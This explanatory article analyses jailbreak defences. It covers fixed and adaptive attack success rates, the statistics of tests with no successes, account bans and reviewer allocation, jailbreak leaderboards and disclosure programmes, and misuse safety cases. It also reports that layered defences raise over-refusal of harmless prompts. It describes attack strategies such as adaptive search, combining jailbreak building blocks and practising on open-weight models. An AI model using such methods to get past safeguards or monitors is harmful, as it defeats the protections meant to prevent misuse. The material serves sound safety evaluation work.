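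The table shows attack success on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. The fixed test used each request once, as written. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote its own prompts from a description of each harmful behaviour. It had up to ten attempts at each behaviour and saw each reply before trying again.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
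|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, spotlighting failed slightly less often than the self-reminder in the fixed test, so a developer might well have picked it. Under the adaptive attack, spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder.

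Most of the increase on Qwen came from having more attempts. On a sample of 100 requests, the fixed test broke the layered defence on 11. The attacker broke it on 41 when it knew only that each attempt had failed and on 48 when it could read the replies, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In OpenAI's GPT-Red experiments, seeing results had a clearer benefit, which grew with the number of queries, so ten attempts may be too few to show it.

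Some of the increase may also come from errors by the single classifier that decided every success. The adaptive attack stopped at the first success. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies, one attempt would produce a false success 3% of the time, but ten attempts would produce at least one 26% of the time. Classifier errors can therefore distort a comparison between one attempt and ten, although Bayoumi and colleagues argue that errors do not affect their comparisons because the same classifier scored everything.

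The layered defence also increased over-refusal. On the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 19.6% and Llama's from 8.0% to 25.6%. The researchers had first tried to avoid this by applying extra protection only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. But the classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

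A small team could run a test like this. Each request took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card, and all eight adaptive runs took about 165 hours. The results cover only two small models, and an attacker with more than ten attempts would probably do better.

### No successes in 300 tests

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare defences fairly. Even when every attack fails, some uncertainty remains, and the amount depends on the number of tests.

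Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from some source and none of them succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If 300 prompts drawn at random from one source produce no harmful replies, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful replies is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would give this result only about 5% of the time. In general, when no test produces a harmful reply, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 harmful replies to a million prompts from the same source.

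The calculation requires independent tests. If the tester writes 30 variations on each of ten requests, the 300 results give less information than 300 unrelated prompts would. The limit also doesn't apply if the developer has already used the same prompts to improve the defence.

Even a perfectly random test doesn't measure how a defence performs on the worst input. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always gets past the defence and the rest never do. A random sample of 300 would miss all the successful prompts 97% of the time. The average success rate would be only 0.01%, but an attacker who found one of those prompts would succeed every time they used it.

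An adaptive test that finds no successful attack does not give a 1% limit either, because the testers did not draw the attacks at random. Nasr and colleagues point out that such a test has only failed to show that the defence is broken. The harder the testers tried, the more reassuring this result is.

Developers can learn more from random tests by estimating how likely each query is to produce a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest such probability in a sample rises predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts help developers prepare for a large volume of similar queries, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find a successful query much sooner than forecast.

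## Defending a deployed system against repeated attempts

A test of a defence lasts for days or weeks, but users can keep attacking a deployed system for as long as it runs. The operator can respond by watching accounts, banning some, patching weaknesses and restricting access. This makes deployment a *repeated game*, in which the players meet many times and each can react to what happened before.

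### What a ban costs an attacker

Suppose that each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, and that the two never happen together. Most attempts lead to neither, so the result depends on which comes first. The account succeeds before the operator bans it with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6, or about 17%.

An attacker who made 300 attempts from one account would succeed 95% of the time if the account were never banned. Bans raise the average number of accounts needed to six. In general, that average is 1 + b/s, where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and b is the chance that it leads to a ban.

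Bans make the attacker pay for new accounts, but the average number of attempts is still 100. The table shows the attacker's average total cost if each attempt costs $0.10.

| Chance of a ban per attempt | Accounts needed | Accounts cost $1 | Accounts cost $10 | Accounts cost $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | $12 | $30 | $210 |
| 5% | 6 | $16 | $70 | $610 |
| 20% | 21 | $31 | $220 | $2,110 |

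If anyone can open an account with a throwaway email address, even a high ban rate is only a minor setback for an attacker. Identity checks and better detection therefore work best together. Neither makes a determined attacker unlikely to succeed, since someone with 20 accounts and a 5% ban rate still succeeds 97% of the time.

Stricter banning also locks out more innocent users. Suppose an honest user sends 1,000 requests a year and each has a 0.01% chance of being wrongly flagged. If a single flag triggers a ban, that user has a 9.5% chance of losing the account within a year. If the operator bans only after the third flag, the risk falls to about 0.015%, but the attacker's chance of success per account rises from 17% to 42%.

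All these figures depend on attempts being independent, which they often aren't. The 1% could be an average over 100 methods, one of which always works while the others never do. An attacker who tries each method once then needs only about 3.5 accounts to find the one that works, and anyone who copies it doesn't have to search.

Attackers can also practise on models with downloadable weights, where nobody bans them. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast from September 2026, discusses jailbreaks that carried over from small downloadable models to frontier systems. If such practice raised the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 20%, the attacker would need 1.25 accounts on average instead of six.

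Some correlations help the operator. When one account is caught, the operator can ban every account that shares its payment card or device, and can use the attempts that led to the ban to retrain the filters.

### Where to send the reviewers

Filters can scan every conversation, but people have time to read only a few. A *Stackelberg security game*, like the earlier one with a guard and two targets, can help divide that time.

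Suppose an operator has one reviewer and two channels, such as a programming interface and a chat app. A successful attack is worth 4 to the attacker on the first channel and 1 on the second, and an attack on a channel under review gains nothing. If the reviewer covers the first channel with probability p, the attacker expects

- 4(1 − p) from the first channel
- p from the second, which has no cover whenever the reviewer is on the first.

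The attacker's expected gains from the two channels are equal at p = 0.8, where each is 0.8. If the reviewer always watched the first channel, the attacker would get 1 from the second. If the reviewer split the time evenly, the attacker would expect 2 from the first. As with the two filters, the attacker may know the probabilities but not which channel the reviewer is watching at any given moment.

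The result depends on how good the reviewer is and how well the operator knows what the attacker wants. If the reviewer catches only 75% of attacks on the channel under review, the best plan is to review the first channel all the time, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 1. If the reviewer is perfect but the first channel is actually worth 8 to the attacker, covering it 80% of the time gives the attacker an expected payoff of 1.6, whereas the best coverage (89%) would have limited it to 0.89.

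*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to oversee AI at three stages. During training, developers could choose at random which raters' answers to recheck, concentrating on those with the most influence on the model. Before release, they could divide reviewers between subjects by considering both how frequent and how harmful mistakes are, since coding mistakes, for example, may be more frequent than medical ones but do less harm. After release, they could use the same reasoning to decide which models should handle the riskiest tasks.

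The evidence for security games comes from physical security. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard have all used them to plan patrols or assign staff, and Kim and colleagues cite estimates that this saved the US government more than $100 million. This is good evidence that large organisations can use the method and save money with it. It is weaker evidence about how many attacks the patrols prevented, and it does not directly concern AI.

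An airport also has a fixed list of places to guard, whereas a chatbot's users can ask about anything. Kim and colleagues list the open-ended range of tasks and the difficulty of estimating payoffs among the unsolved problems. But attackers target chatbots much more often than airports, so an operator can at least learn from experience which channels they prefer.

### How hard current models are to break

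The cost of a successful attack varies greatly between models. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published results for four leading models in its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The testers built jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

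Testing was done in three stages to save money. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per subject. Those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choice | Average cost to find one at random |
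|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit, because 1,000 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. The same figure appears wherever the random search found nothing, including for biological requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It therefore depends on the size of the test and cannot be used to tell which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

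The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports $24 per jailbreak for cyber requests to Grok 4.5, calculated by dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report's more elaborate estimate is $206 for an attacker who needs just one jailbreak and has to confirm that it is reliable, and $954 if that attacker skips the cheap first stage. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the testers tried.

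These estimates include the price of the queries but not the cost of accounts lost to bans. In the random search, about one combination in 16 worked against Grok 4.5, and the first stage took 40 requests per combination, so finding a universal jailbreak would take roughly 640 requests in that stage alone. If each request carried a 5% chance of a ban, the attacker would lose about 32 accounts. At $10 each, those accounts would cost more than five times as much as the queries.

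Other limitations make the models look more secure than they are. In a sample labelled by people, the automated judges missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2% of the failures. More importantly, the tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Testing of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this matters. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

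AISI, a government body, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems that came out six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the second. Both tests were about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

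In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, reports that protection is uneven. One model withstood biological requests for about five hours but other harmful requests for about 10 minutes. Recent models from different companies lasted between 30 minutes and five hours. More capable models were only slightly more robust, which Davies takes as evidence that the improvement came from companies' work on safeguards.

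Davies also calls time a rough measure. OpenAI has described how AISI, in their work together, had unreleased versions of the safeguards, could read the safety monitors' reasoning, and tested with some protections switched off. An outsider without this access would probably need longer, but thousands may be trying at once, and only one has to succeed and share the result.

Later results show more progress, but some attacks still succeed. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures seem to describe the models' own refusals, so they probably understate the protection of the full system, which also has filters.

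Security rankings can change quickly. In August 2026, F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, gave Grok 4.5 a score of 45, the lowest in its security index, and Claude Fable 5 a score of 98. This agrees with FAR.AI's results. Grok 4.5's predecessor had scored 70. In a later version of the table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranks third with 93.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

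An attacker who fails against one model can try another. If two models are equally useful to the attacker, and one costs $58 to break and the other $14,200, the attacker will pay $58. If the company with the stronger model raises its figure to $50,000, it protects its own reputation, but the attack still costs $58. This resembles the reviewer's two channels, except that each channel belongs to a different company and nobody decides how to divide the protection between them.

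Strong safeguards on one model still help if other models are less capable, or if the company reports a failed attempt to the police. They also help if attackers don't know which model is weakest, though public rankings make that easier to learn. FAR.AI publishes its ranking partly to put pressure on companies with weak safeguards. It also proposes a minimum standard based on defences that some developers already use, so that attackers have fewer easy alternatives.

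Models with downloadable weights are the hardest alternative to block. Users run them on their own computers, so the developer has no account to ban and users can switch off any filter. AISI adds that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that developers cannot patch copies people have already downloaded.

Banning users from a hosted model protects a capability only until open models catch up. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A few months can still be useful, because if a closed model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can give defenders a head start on fixing them before an open model can find them too.

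Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open models of proteins and was selective in what it removed, but that further training could sometimes undo it.

### Different access for different users

An operator can use what it knows about each account to treat users differently. The filter described earlier flags 95% of hostile requests and 1% of harmless ones. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, a single flagged request means only a 9% chance that its sender is hostile, but a second in a row raises the chance to 90%.

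An account's history can justify stricter treatment than any single message would. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. These users may get no help with a question whose answer could help either a defender or an attacker, while other users still get an answer.

The calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes about one person are independent. A toxicologist whose everyday questions look dangerous will trigger the filter repeatedly, so an operator who relied on the 90% figure would ban the people with the best reasons to ask. Verified access is meant to solve this. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight to make up for any restrictions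 the developer relaxes. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted cyber defenders tiered access, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi.

Verification works for the same reason as a good feature in a credit score, because a researcher at a university already has the evidence, while an attacker would have to fake it. But a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, especially if the operator stops monitoring verified users.

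Tiers make it harder to say how secure a model is, because the same model may have different safeguards in each tier. The GovAI report therefore recommends that developers separately assess every major way of offering a model. Even an ordinary setting can matter a lot. When Cisco, which sells security products, tested Grok 4.1 Fast with multi-turn attacks, switching on reasoning mode lowered the attacks' success rate by 45 percentage points.

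### Reporting and patching jailbreaks

A patch can make a jailbreak useless to everyone who has it, while a ban removes only one account. Before patching a jailbreak, the operator has to learn that it exists. Someone who finds one can report it, publish it, sell it or keep it for their own use, and the operator influences this choice through the terms it offers.

Those terms were poor in August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026; Gleave leads FAR.AI). Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report jailbreaks. Both paid rewards for weapons-related jailbreaks, but those programmes required researchers to keep their findings secret even after a fix. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws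 or had no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Keeping a jailbreak secret gives the developer time to prepare a patch. However, if the researcher who found it can't tell other companies, their models stay exposed, and a researcher who expects neither payment nor credit may post it online. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, although they have a reason to understate it.

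Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected company at once and let the researcher publish after a limited time. Software security has had an organisation of this kind since 1988. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 comes closer to this proposal. It pays nothing, but it accepts reports from anyone without a secrecy agreement and lets researchers inform other companies.

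Google argues that reporting programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. In AISI's experience with GPT-5.6, new jailbreaks kept appearing after OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones, which suggests that patches can block known attacks quickly and still leave many related ones. Developers also have to make sure that later changes don't undo a patch, so OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

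### From attacker effort to risk

A developer still has to decide whether seven hours of an attacker's time, or six accounts, is enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could build one by estimating harm from attackers' effort. Its example concerns novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who need weeks of help to cause large-scale harm.

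Testers first try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time they spend getting past the safeguards. When a tester would normally be banned, the developer adds time to the tester's total instead, because a ban would interrupt the test. A second group of testers works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks.

Let E(r) be the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests, and Q the number of requests a novice would make per day if there were no safeguards. If p₀(t) is the chance of causing the harm after t days with an unguarded model, the chance p₁ with the guarded model satisfies

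p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q).

The attacker makes the same progress as before but takes E(r) longer. The developer then combines this with estimates of how many people try each year, how long they are willing to spend and how much damage a successful attack would do.

Suppose that ten novices try each year, and that each has a 10% chance of succeeding after getting 200 answers from the model. At ten requests a day, getting those answers from an unguarded model takes 20 days. If 60% of the novices persist that long, the expected number of successes is 0.6 a year (10 × 60% × 10%). Suppose safeguards then add half a day per request. Getting the answers now takes 120 days, and if only 5% persist, the expected number falls to 0.05 a year. If experts estimate 0.03 successes a year without the model, the guarded model adds 0.02 and the unguarded model adds 0.57.

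A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because the attacker has to find it only once. If that takes three days, the project grows from 20 days to 23. The seven hours AISI's experts needed would add about one working day. A novice would take longer to find a jailbreak, but one who downloads a working jailbreak adds almost no time. In such cases, the system's safety depends on how quickly the operator detects the jailbreak and responds.

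Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release, search the internet for new jailbreaks, and fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the agreed limit. In one of their simulations, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to reach the limit because novices needed time to finish their projects. Responding within a month would be fast enough in that case, but far too slow for a cyberattack that takes two days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

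They also describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to guess how many people will try and how long they will persist, and in the example above, the result is proportional to both guesses. The developer can choose pessimistic values, but if every guess is pessimistic, the estimate may show an unacceptable risk for a reasonably safe system.

The estimate counts only the risk that the developer's own model adds, which looks small if novices can already get the same help from a competitor's poorly defended model for $58. Every developer could make this argument about the others, so every safety case could succeed while the total risk stayed high.
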